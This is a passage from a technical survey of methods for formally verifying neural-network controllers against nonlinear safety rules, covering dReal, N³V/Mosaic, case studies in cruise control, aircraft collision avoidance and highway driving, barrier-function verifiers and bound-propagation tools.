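Rules about steering or rotation often contain sines, and rules about decay contain exponentials. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition doesn't apply to either. Teuber and colleagues leave such rules to future work with suitable SMT solvers. dReal is one candidate. It accepts these functions but guarantees only δ-completeness, the weaker property that Gao and colleagues defined.

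dReal loosens each condition by a small δ that the user chooses, so that t > 0 becomes t > −δ. Its answer is either "unsat" (the original formula has no solution) or "δ-sat" (the loosened one has a solution), and where both are true, it may give either.

Take the tent's region [0, 1] again, where x = z, and suppose that the bad behaviour is x > sin z + c. The difference z − sin z is largest at z = 1, where it is about 0.1585. With δ = 0.001, the possible answers are:

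| Constant c | Real violation? | Violation of the loosened rule? | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | yes | yes | δ-sat |
| 0.159 | no | yes | δ-sat or unsat |
| 0.2 | no | no | unsat |

"δ-sat" therefore establishes that the network is within δ of breaking the rule, but not that it is unsafe. Being that close may be reason enough to retrain it. The user can test the point dReal found against the original rule, using interval arithmetic to control rounding error. If the point breaks the rule, the violation is real. Otherwise, there may still be a violation elsewhere.

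A smaller δ often settles the question. With δ = 0.0001, the loosened rule for c = 0.159 has no violation, so dReal must return "unsat". But if c equals 1 − sin 1 exactly, the two sides touch at z = 1, and dReal may still return "δ-sat" no matter how small δ is. JET has the same difficulty with the constant 0.25. Both programs search through boxes with interval arithmetic, but JET reports a leftover box as "unknown", while dReal reports "δ-sat".

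If dReal replaced the exact solver in Mosaic's filter, an answer of "unsat" for every region would still prove the network safe. This also holds for rules with sines and exponentials, as long as the linear bounds on those functions are valid. A region where dReal answered "δ-sat" would count as unresolved unless someone confirmed a real violation in it.

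## What has been proved or refuted this way, and at what cost?

A query covers a single decision by the network, but a car makes thousands of decisions on every trip, and each one changes the situation it faces next. We would learn little about crashes from a correct answer to the wrong query. To get the right query, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer derive it from a proof about the physical system, using a method they named VerSAILLE.

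### From a safety proof to a query

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computation with physical motion. Such a program can assign values, test conditions, choose freely among several actions, and let variables follow a differential equation. It can also repeat a step any number of times, which the logic writes with a star. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. For cruise control, with p as the gap to the car in front, the safety claim is

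initial conditions → [(controller; motion)*] p > 0.

The star puts no limit on the number of repetitions, so the claim has no time limit either.

The controller in this formula is a control envelope, which describes all permitted actions instead of one particular strategy. An engineer proves the claim once, for example in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof needs an invariant: a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after any permitted action and the motion that follows it. A technique called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a monitor, a formula that is true only if an action is permitted in the current state. The query for the network is

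invariant and not monitor.

If Teuber and colleagues' verifier finds this unsatisfiable, the network never chooses a forbidden action in a state that satisfies the invariant. The system starts in such a state, the network's action is permitted, and the proof guarantees that the next decision also starts in such a state, so by induction the system stays safe forever. To formalize this argument, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program in the same logic. The program assigns the outputs arbitrary values and continues only if they match what the network computes.

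A satisfiable result proves less than an unsatisfiable one. It shows that the network leaves the envelope somewhere, but the real system may never reach that state, and the envelope may forbid some harmless actions. So although Mosaic is complete for the query, it does not decide whether the car will ever crash.

### The cruise-control formulas

As before, v is the relative velocity (negative when the gap is closing) and a is the relative acceleration, so full braking means a = B. The invariant is

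p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v².

Full braking preserves the second condition. The gap changes at rate v and the velocity at rate a, so 2Bp − v² changes at rate 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a), which is zero when a = B. (If 2Bp equals v² exactly while the gap is closing, full braking brings the gap to exactly zero. The claim p > 0 therefore needs a strict inequality here, although the paper prints ≥.)

The monitor permits an action if at least one of these conditions holds:

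- a = B
- a = 0 and 2B(p + Tv) > v²
- −B ≤ a ≤ A, and 2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)², and (−v > Ta or v > 0 or v² < 2ap)

The paper sets A, like B, to 100, and T to 0.1. (It writes full braking as −B in the envelope and B in the monitor. Only B fits the formulas above.)

Take a gap of 5 and a relative velocity of −25. The invariant holds, because 2Bp is 1,000 and v² is 625. If the network chooses a = 0, the gap after 0.1 seconds is 2.5, and 2B × 2.5 is only 500, so the car could no longer stop in time. For positive a, the third condition reduces to

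a² − 600a + 12,500 < 0,

which holds for a above about 21.6, up to the limit of 100. A network that brakes less than this has left the envelope.

### Refuting and retraining a cruise-control network

The larger of Teuber and colleagues' two cruise-control networks made this mistake. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. N³V found that the network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. When they simulated journeys from states in the regions N³V reported, one ended in a crash after the network made a wrong decision near a gap of 5 and a velocity of −25.

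To repair the network, they gave it a second round of training in which about 13% of the simulated journeys started inside these counterexample regions, so it trained more often on situations it had handled wrongly. After two iterations, N³V certified the new network everywhere except in a small box where the gap is between 0 and 0.08 and the relative velocity is between −2 and 0.1. The safety proof for the car did not have to change, because it concerns the envelope rather than a particular network.

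Because of this exception, the unlimited guarantee in the paper's comparison table ("safe for ∞") applies only to the network together with the backup controller that Teuber and colleagues propose, which brakes fully inside the box. The table lists N³V as covering 100% of the state space, which is correct after rounding because the box makes up less than 0.001% of the area where the invariant holds. But the proof by induction requires every decision to be permitted. A journey that starts outside the box may enter it, and from then on the network alone has no guarantee.

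### General solvers on the same networks

Teuber and colleagues also ran six general solvers on both versions of this network, with the network and the rule written as one formula and a limit of 12 hours per run.

| Program | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal | no answer in 12 hours | no answer in 12 hours |
| cvc5 | no answer in 12 hours | no answer in 12 hours |
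| MathSAT | no answer in 12 hours | no answer in 12 hours |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| N³V | unsafe, 87 s | safe outside the box, 124 s |

Z3 failed on the whole network, but N³V also uses it for exact checks, where each problem has only two variables. Because the solver is the same in both cases, most of the difference must come from how Mosaic divides the problem.

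A more specialized method did no better. Genin and colleagues had verified a simplified aircraft controller by replacing curved conditions with boxes and giving the resulting linear problem to an SMT solver. They did not publish their networks or exact formulas, so Teuber and colleagues rebuilt the method for cruise control. The rebuilt version ran for more than 50 hours on the network before retraining without finishing.

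Teuber and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves, once each, on a problem they had chosen. The gap between two minutes and no answer in 12 hours is too large to be due to chance, but experts in the other solvers might find a better encoding.

### Why closed-loop tools give a different guarantee

A closed-loop verifier analyzes the network and the physical system together. It starts with a set of possible states, computes all the actions the network might take, and encloses all the states that could follow. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps and checks that no enclosure touches an unsafe state. This time limit is part of the problem statement, even in *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a recent verifier of this type.

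Each enclosure usually contains some states that the real system cannot reach, and the next step has to start from every state in the enclosure. Over many steps, the enclosures can grow until they touch the unsafe set even though the system is safe, so extending the time limit does not lead to a guarantee for all time.

Teuber and colleagues tried four closed-loop tools from a 2022 competition on a small part of the cruise-control problem.

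| Tool | Configurations tried | Share of states | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 s, after 711 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | unknown |
| N³V | 1 | 100%, except the small box | safe without time limit, after 124 s |

The 0.1 seconds that NNV managed is the length of a single control interval. (The paper's text gives the original larger network as the subject of this test, but the 124 seconds for N³V belong to the retrained one.)

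Such a tool can give an unlimited guarantee by proving that no step leads from inside the invariant to outside it. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, which accepts only linear constraints, so they had to replace the parabola 2Bp = v² with straight lines. If the set of starting states is slightly too large, it contains states from which no controller can avoid a crash, and the proof fails for every network. Making the set slightly too small omits states near the edge of the invariant, where mistakes are most likely.

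Teuber and colleagues chose the smaller set and discarded velocities within 5 of the limit. At a gap of 2, the limit is −20, so the test covered closing speeds only up to 15. For gaps between 2 and 3, NNV then "verified" both the retrained network and the original, for which N³V had found real counterexamples. The error on the original network comes from the approximation they supplied and doesn't show a bug in NNV.

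The table makes closed-loop tools look worse than they are. N³V's 124 seconds do not include the work of designing an envelope and proving it safe, which requires a person with some knowledge of the system. Closed-loop tools don't need an envelope, so they can analyze systems for which nobody has found an invariant, and a guarantee for a few seconds is enough for a short manoeuvre such as parking. The 2024 figures also don't measure the speed of the newer version of NNV that Tumlin and colleagues describe, which supports more kinds of networks.

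### Advising pilots

The largest study in the 2024 paper concerns vertical collision avoidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, which warns pilots of other aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Earlier researchers had trained the 270-ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory, to replace its vertical advice.

Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and its invariant from a proof about ACAS X that Jeannin and colleagues had published years earlier. They checked eight networks against the envelope for relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. In these checks, the other aircraft (the intruder) flies level.

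| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
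| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

The eight runs took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor. Deciding whether each network is safe would have taken about four hours, because a program could stop at the first counterexample. The other 24 hours went into listing every region that contains a violation.

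In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then tells the pilot to descend at that rate instead, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. A different advisory would have avoided this.

Only the proof for "do not climb" needed the exact filter. Both "safe" results apply only when the intruder flies level. In a non-exhaustive search for violations with climbing or descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues found some for these two networks as well. (They interpreted the advised vertical speed in this search as relative to the intruder. For level intruders, the two possible interpretations coincide.) Like Jeannin and colleagues, they also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", so the proofs don't cover cases where a network wrongly indicates that there is no danger.

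The network with 49,428 regions is not necessarily nine times as unsafe as the one with 5,259, because regions differ in size and can be counted more than once.

### An airship that never crashed in simulation

The third study in the paper is about steering an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. An earlier proof treated this as a game between the pilot and the wind, in which the wind can blow in the worst possible way within fixed bounds. Teuber and colleagues translated the proof into differential dynamic logic and trained a network for 1.4 million steps. The network then flew the airship for 30,000 simulated steps without a crash.

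N³V nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions over large parts of the input space for obstacles with a circumference of 40. The simulation had drawn each gust from a uniform distribution, which almost never produces the dangerous sequences of gusts. Even a much longer test of the same kind could easily have missed the problem.

With a four-second limit on each exact check, the run took 4.1 hours and confirmed violations in 72 regions. The paper's main text calls the network provably unsafe in large parts of the input space, while its appendix uses the weaker "potentially unsafe". The appendix's wording is safer because the solver left other regions unresolved.

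Even the confirmed violations may or may not be serious, depending on the wind. The network fails against a worst-case wind, but its crash rate might be very low if gusts were independent and uniformly random. This analysis does not estimate that rate.

### Driving on a highway

In 2025, the organizers of the ABZ conference, which is about formal methods, published a case study in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied VerSAILLE and N³V to its single-lane version. (They call the tool NCubeV.)

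This problem is harder than cruise control, because the other car can change its speed at any time. The brakes of the controlled car may also vary in strength. Let b be the weakest deceleration it can rely on and B the strongest that either car can produce. With x₁ and v₁ for the position and speed of the controlled car, x₂ and v₂ for the car in front, and L for the length of a car, the main part of the invariant is

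x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

The two sides compare where the cars would stop. With both cars driving at 30 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the controlled car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the front car needs 90, so the difference in position must exceed 22.5 metres plus L. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car that stays within the envelope never collides, for any values of these constants and however much its reaction times vary below a fixed limit.

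The largest of the network's three outputs determines whether to brake, keep the current speed or accelerate. Braking is always permitted, so a counterexample is a state where braking is required but the network outputs another action. Prebet and colleagues trained and analyzed two networks.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 512 | 32 |
| Cars covered by the query | 2 | 2 to 5 |
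| Time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in normal simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crashes occurred in simulations started from points in the counterexample regions. They show that many of the violations are dangerous. There are fewer crashes than regions because a forbidden action leads to a crash only if the traffic then develops badly.

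Ordinary testing had found nothing wrong with either network. The first had no crashes in 1,000 simulated journeys, but the simulated cars in front rarely brake hard. When Prebet and colleagues made them do so, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 journeys. They trained the second network under harsher conditions, with 80% of the journeys starting in states that satisfied the invariant and each car having a 15% chance per step of starting an emergency stop. They also assumed brakes of constant strength. This network had no crashes in 1,000 journeys with hard braking, but N³V still found thousands of regions where it breaks the rule.

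The two columns don't show which network is safer. The queries cover different numbers of cars and make different assumptions about the brakes, and the networks have different sizes.

### When the simulator and the proof disagree

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the safety proof. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the controlled car crashed even when it braked fully from the start. These crashes were caused by the simulator, which moves the cars in small time steps and makes an error in each. They disappeared with smaller steps, while almost all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

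The simulator also differed from the written specification. Its "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. If a car drives at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command lowers the target to 15 m/s, and the car still accelerates. The proof did not apply to networks trained with such commands, including those supplied with the case study. So Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained their own networks.

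An unlimited guarantee depends on how well the proof's equations describe the actual machine. N³V cannot check this because its only input is the query.

### Guarding a network instead of verifying it

A program can also evaluate the monitor before each action while the car is driving, which requires no network verification. Prebet and colleagues tested two versions of this on their first network. One replaces every forbidden action with a fixed fallback, here braking. The other, known as shielding, chooses the permitted action that the network rates highest.

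When the front car braked hard, the fixed fallback and shielding both reduced crashes from 99.6% of journeys to none. In normal traffic, the fixed fallback lowered the average reward from 17.63 to 16.72, while shielding left it unchanged. For a network that N³V has refuted, this remedy takes much less work than repeated retraining.

A runtime shield doesn't replace verification in every case. It has to run on the vehicle at every step and needs a safe action to fall back on. With a continuous range of actions, it would also have to search for a permitted one. Verification before deployment avoids these requirements when it succeeds and shows where the network is wrong when it fails.

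### Larger networks and later uses

The highway study raised the size of the largest network N³V has analyzed from 270 ReLUs to 512. That network was unsafe, so the two aircraft networks are still the largest that N³V has proved safe. This reflects the available networks more than the tool's limits, because N³V must search the whole input space to list every counterexample region, just as it must to prove safety. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe without a time limit.

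For rules that cover the full input range, Teuber and colleagues write that other recent work had reached networks of 100 ReLUs, and that earlier unlimited-time proofs in similar settings had reached about 30.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) accounts for rounding errors in the deployed network. The query adds an unknown error ε to the network's output, and N³V checks that the rule holds for every ε between −δ and δ. If it does, a separate program generates fixed-point code (which stores numbers with a set number of binary places) whose error stays below δ, so the guarantee covers the code that runs on the hardware.

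This work also revealed a weakness in the cruise-control envelope from 2024. In the formulas above, when the gap is closing fast and 2Bp is barely larger than v², only full braking keeps the car inside the invariant. If the brakes deliver slightly less than that, 2Bp − v² falls and the car may no longer be able to stop. No network can compensate for this, because full braking is already the maximum. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore changed the envelope and verified safety again with bounded errors. They found the aircraft envelope robust to a limited extent.

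Samuel Teuber, the first author of the Mosaic paper, is also an author of both later studies. No unrelated group appears to have published results obtained with N³V or repeated its comparisons with other tools.

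## How do other methods handle nonlinear rules?

In the case studies so far, a person supplied the invariant and the network was the controller. Control engineers also train networks to serve as the invariant. This again produces a nonlinear rule, because the network has to fit the system's equations of motion. Several groups have developed verifiers for such rules, and their methods differ from Mosaic in what they guarantee and which networks they can handle.

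### Learned barrier functions

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state of a system. Let C be the set of states where h is at least 0. The function proves safety if C contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and if the system can never leave C.

For a small example using the tent g, suppose the state is a single number z, which changes at the rate 1 − z², and let h(z) = g(z) − 0.5. Then C is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. At the left edge, h has slope 1 and z changes at the rate 0.75, so h rises. At the right edge, h has slope −1 and z changes at the rate −1.25, so h rises there too. The system therefore can't leave C.

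Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that a test of this kind is exact for ReLU networks, under mild assumptions about the shape of C. Let w be the vector of slopes of h on a linear region, and let f(x) be the velocity of the system in state x. The system never leaves C exactly when

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point (where h = 0) of every region that the boundary properly crosses. Regions that the boundary misses, or touches only at a corner, need no check. In the tent example, h is −0.5 throughout [−1, 0], so that region doesn't matter.

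Points where several regions meet are difficult to handle because h has no single slope there. Some earlier methods treat the derivative of ReLU as a step function, which Ren and colleagues consider unjustified for this purpose. A 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues avoids that assumption, but it must check every combination of regions that meet on the boundary. If 10 regions share a point, it must check 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, whereas the newer condition needs at most 10 checks.

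The verification algorithm has three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** Pick one point with h < 0 and one with h > 0, and keep halving the segment between them until its ends almost meet. Interval bounds fix the phases of most neurons there. The program tries both phases for the others until it finds a region that the boundary crosses.
2. **Follow the boundary.** For each face of the region, use a linear program to test whether the boundary passes through it. If so, add the regions on the other side that the boundary also crosses. Stop when no new regions appear.
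3. **Check each region.** An optimizer looks for a boundary point with w · f(x) < 0. If it finds one, C is not invariant. Otherwise, an SMT solver tries to prove that no such point exists.

The second step resembles the traversal method of Xu and colleagues but visits only regions along the boundary. It finds all of these regions if the boundary is connected.

When the equations of motion are polynomial, Z3 can do the last check exactly, which makes the method complete. For sines and exponentials, Ren and colleagues use dReal, which guarantees only δ-completeness. They used dReal for all the nonlinear systems in their experiments, but it resolved every case. The method verified 17 barrier functions and refuted seven. The table shows the slowest run for each system.

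| System | State variables | ReLUs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 192 | 13 minutes | refuted |
| Complex | 3 | 192 | 5.5 hours | verified |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 6.3 hours | refuted |
| Decay | 6 | 24 | 8.6 hours | refuted |

The number of state variables matters more here than the number of neurons. Linear4d is a linear system, so each of its final checks is only a linear program, and most of the hours must go to finding and processing the regions.

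In the same tests, the 2023 method verified five barrier functions, all for Arch3. On the other systems it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Ren and colleagues write that their method was consistently faster, but in one of their results it took 205 seconds and the 2023 method took 198.

### What this shares with Mosaic

Both methods replace the network with an affine function on each linear region and give a solver a small nonlinear problem whose only variables are the inputs.

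The barrier method has nothing like Mosaic's treatment of logic. Its formula always has the same form: for some region, the state lies in that region and on the boundary, and h is falling. One inequality defines the initial set, and another defines the unsafe set. The method would first need an extra step to split up a rule like those in the aircraft study.

Mosaic cannot express the barrier rule directly, because its queries concern a network's inputs and outputs, and the slope w is neither. Adding layers that output w wouldn't work, because w jumps between regions and a ReLU network is continuous. But Mosaic's counterexample regions store the affine function, which includes the slope, so a modified filter could in principle check this rule.

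### Adding the rule to the network

Bound propagation avoids enumerating linear regions. It starts from a box of inputs and computes, for each operation in the network, one linear function that is never above the true value and one that is never below it. A nonlinear rule can simply become a few more operations. For the tent, these would compute

s = x − z² − 0.3,

and the rule x ≤ z² + 0.3 holds if the upper bound on s is never positive.

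If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier cuts the box or fixes a neuron's phase, then computes the bound again. This is the branch-and-bound scheme that Bunel and colleagues identified in Reluplex and Planet. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends it from ReLUs to other functions. A ReLU has an obvious cutting point at 0, but a sine or a square does not. The paper's method, GenBaB, computes good cutting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. It also uses the linear bounds to estimate quickly which cut would help most. GenBaB is part of the verifier αβ-CROWN.

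One of its applications is electrical grids, where networks predict how to run generators so that supply meets demand. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark based on this problem. One part of each network makes the prediction using only ReLUs. A second part measures how far the prediction violates the grid's physical constraints, using squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids. The designers put these functions inside the network because the VNN-LIB format has no trigonometric functions. The networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. Even without the sines, cosines and sigmoids, an exact check on each linear region would have to handle polynomials in hundreds of variables.

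Bound propagation scales well because each operation needs only a short calculation and a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. One box can also cover many linear regions. The method works with any function that has known linear bounds, so it isn't limited to ReLU networks.

### When the rule holds with equality

Suppose a verifier checks the rule x ≤ z² + c on the tent for z between −1 and 2. It cuts the range in half at 0.5, then keeps halving the piece that starts at 0.5 and extends to the right. The tent's output is at most z everywhere in the right half. In a box from 0.5 to 0.5 + w, the tangent to z² at the midpoint gives a lower bound on z². The resulting upper bound on x − z² − c is largest at z = 0.5, where it equals w²/4 + 0.25 − c.

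| Box | Upper bound for c = 0.3 | Upper bound for c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.25] | 0.0906 | 0.1406 |
| [0.5, 0.875] | −0.0148 | 0.0352 |
| [0.5, 0.6875] | not needed | 0.0088 |

For c = 0.3, the bound becomes negative in the second box, which proves the rule there. For c = 0.25, the bound is w²/4. It shrinks by a factor of four with each cut but never reaches zero, so the search never settles this case, as with JET's interval bounds.

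Such cases arise in a common engineering task, proving that a system settles at a resting point. Engineers do this with a Lyapunov function V, whose rate of change along the system's paths must be negative everywhere except at that point. The system doesn't move at the resting point, so the rate there is exactly zero, and nearby it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by excluding a box that extends 10⁻⁶ from the resting point in every direction, so its proof does not cover the inside of the box.

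### Bounds on slopes and products

The slopes of a barrier function with smooth activations such as tanh change from point to point, so the verifier has to bound the slopes as well. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

A control barrier function B leaves the choice of control open. In every state of C, at least one permitted control must satisfy

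(rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary B is 0, so B must not fall there. Further inside it may fall, but not too fast. The condition applies throughout C, whereas Ren and colleagues check only the boundary.

The rate of change of B is the product of its slopes and the system's velocity. The slopes are themselves products, with one matrix for each layer. To bound a product pq, Vertovec and colleagues use a method called McCormick relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

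pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right side is linear in p and q. The upper limits of p and q give a second lower bound of the same kind, and the method combines the two. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, for instance, the first bound is 0, while the true product at p = q = 0.5 is 0.25. If both lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the bound at that point is 0.1875, so halving the ranges cuts the error to a quarter. Mosaic uses OVERT, which instead handles a product by using two logarithms and an exponential.

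The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and subdivides those where the bounds are too loose. B is a valid control barrier function if the linear conditions hold everywhere, but it may still be valid if they fail.

Vertovec and colleagues report that they can verify larger networks than tools based on SMT solvers, whose running time grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of state variables. This criticism applies when the solver receives the entire network. Mosaic and the method of Ren and colleagues avoid giving the solver the entire network, but only for piecewise linear networks.

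### Fitting the bound to the region

Bound propagation usually works with boxes, but the regions that matter in control problems often have slanted sides. For example, suppose a rule requires a quantity to stay negative on the triangle where u and w are at least 0 and u + w is at most 1, and bound propagation gives the upper bound u + w − 1.5. This bound is at most −0.5 over the triangle, which proves the rule, but it reaches 0.5 over the box where u and w each range from 0 to 1, which is too high to prove it.

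Fit-LRP, the method of Yarbrough and colleagues, computes the bound in the same way but uses a small linear program to find its maximum over the actual region instead of the box around it. If the region isn't convex, the method splits it into convex pieces and solves one linear program for each. In a spacecraft-docking problem, the maximum of one bound over the box was +23.1, at a corner outside the region. The maximum over the region was −0.82, so the verifier didn't have to make any cuts.

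αβ-CROWN already had a technique for using slanted constraints, called Clip-and-Verify. According to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it reduced the problem size and running time by over half when verifying Lyapunov functions. But it processes the constraints one at a time, so its result is only approximate when there are several.

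Yarbrough and colleagues compared the two on Lyapunov functions for a robot arm and an epidemic model. The Lyapunov functions were ReLU networks and the controllers were tanh networks, with 256 neurons for the robot arm.

| | Robot arm | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 8 |
| Linear regions of the Lyapunov function | 3,068 | 2,710 |
| αβ-CROWN on a graphics processor, all regions at once | 7.6 h | 7.1 h |
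| αβ-CROWN on one processor core, region by region | 2.7 h | 1.7 h |
| Fit-LRP on one processor core, region by region | 2.3 h | 1.2 h |

The paper, which is still under review, emphasizes that Fit-LRP on a single core was faster than a graphics processor. Most of that gain comes from treating each linear region separately, which αβ-CROWN can also do. The slope of the Lyapunov function is constant within a region, so the verifier only has to bound the controller and the equations of motion. Bound propagation also benefits from enumerating linear regions, as Mosaic does.

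Fit-LRP helps most with the hardest regions. In one region of the robot-arm problem, the largest rate of change was −0.000053, the smallest margin of all. αβ-CROWN needed 36,372 branches there, 13 times as many as in the next hardest region, but only 1,890 with Fit-LRP as its final step. A near-tie takes much more work but can still be decided this way, unlike an exact tie.

### Convex relaxations

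Another approach relaxes the whole problem, without splitting, into a convex problem that a solver can optimize globally. In 2019, Chongli Qin and colleagues did this for several nonlinear rules, including one that a learned model of a pendulum must not add energy to the pendulum.

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, relax the activation functions instead of the rule. They describe each neuron by quadratic inequalities in its input and output. For a ReLU with incoming sum b and output f, an exact description of this kind is

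f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and f·(f − b) = 0.

The equation requires f to be 0 or b, and the inequalities select the larger one.

A proof then consists of writing the safety margin as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For the tent, let f₁ = ReLU(z) and f₂ = ReLU(z − 1), so that x = f₁ − 2f₂. Multiplying out confirms that

z² + c − x = (z − f₁)² + (f₁ − ½)² + 2f₂ + (c − ¼) − 2f₁(f₁ − z).

The last term is zero because f₁ is the output of a ReLU. The squares and f₂ cannot be negative, so the margin is at least c − ¼. This proves the rule for every c ≥ 0.25 without case splits, including the exact tie at c = 0.25 that branch and bound could not settle.

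In larger problems, a solver searches for the right combination of terms using a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem with matrix variables. Solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic, so a certificate with no slack may be hard to confirm. If the solver finds no certificate, the network may be unsafe or the relaxation may be too loose.

Tanh has no exact description by polynomials. Khalife and colleagues generate candidate inequalities from sample points, then prove each one using a polynomial approximation with a known error bound. Their framework accepts safe sets with flat faces as well as ellipsoids, so it can express some quadratic rules directly. It doesn't offer a general way to handle polynomial atoms nested in "and", "or" and "not".

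### Nonlinear rules in the competitions

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers, though mostly on linear rules. αβ-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Stony Brook researchers built it in two months, mostly by directing the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Even on the ACAS Xu networks, a benchmark well suited to path enumeration, nnenum trailed three tools that solved all 186 problems. It solved 183 and received a penalty for one wrong answer.

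The standard problem format expresses the input constraints as an "or" of "ands", and the output constraints the same way. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains deeply nested rules like those in the aircraft study. Some come from nonlinear problems that their designers simplified. One, for example, tests whether a controller for a small flying vehicle is stable, but replaces the vehicle's equations of motion with a ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a "safe" answer applies to the imitation.

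The closest match to Mosaic's task is a benchmark introduced in 2026 whose name refers to nonlinear adaptive cruise control. It has one network and 50 problems, available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, and Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of it. It was one of six benchmarks in the extended track, where the best tool on each receives 100 points. αβ-CROWN scored 600, so it must have been best or joint best on this one. N³V did not take part, so the result doesn't show which of the two handles such rules better.

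The 2026 organizers also changed how they judge counterexamples that narrowly miss the query's conditions. Earlier competitions accepted them within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original query and the other about the loosened one. Now the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers no longer use that counterexample to penalize a tool that answered "safe".

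### Is completeness worth the cost?

The table compares the methods on polynomial rules. The last column gives the largest examples mentioned so far, which come from different problems and are not upper limits on what the methods can handle.

| Method | How it treats the rule | Always a definite answer, given enough time? | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Exact check on each region that violates a linear version | Yes, for ReLU networks | 512 ReLUs |
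| Ren and colleagues | Exact check on each region along the boundary | Yes, with an exact solver | 192 ReLUs |
| αβ-CROWN with GenBaB | Linear bounds and case splits | No | 680,000 parameters (grid benchmark) |
| Fit-LRP | Linear bounds fitted to each region | No | 256 tanh neurons and a ReLU Lyapunov function |

Supporters of incomplete methods can argue that exact ones take too long. Verifying a six-dimensional barrier function with only 24 neurons took 8.6 hours, and Mosaic's worst-case running time grows even faster with the number of inputs. A theoretical guarantee also helps little if the verifier runs out of time. When Konstantin Kaulen tested image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, αβ-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, even though the rules were linear. If only near-ties are hard to verify, an engineer can often retrain the network to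 leave a larger margin.

Ren and colleagues object that methods based on merely sufficient conditions can reject valid barrier functions and cannot prove that one is invalid. The second objection doesn't apply to every branch-and-bound method. Fit-LRP, for example, tests the point where its bound is largest, and if the rule fails there, it has found a real counterexample. But when such a method returns "unknown", the engineer can't tell whether to retrain the network or wait longer.

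Retraining also can't create a margin where the rule leaves none. The original cruise-control rule leaves no margin at the edge of its invariant, so proving that the network's output is within 0.001 of full braking would not prove that it follows the rule there. The engineer would have to change the rule, as Teuber, Lohar and Beckert did, and prove the new one safe.

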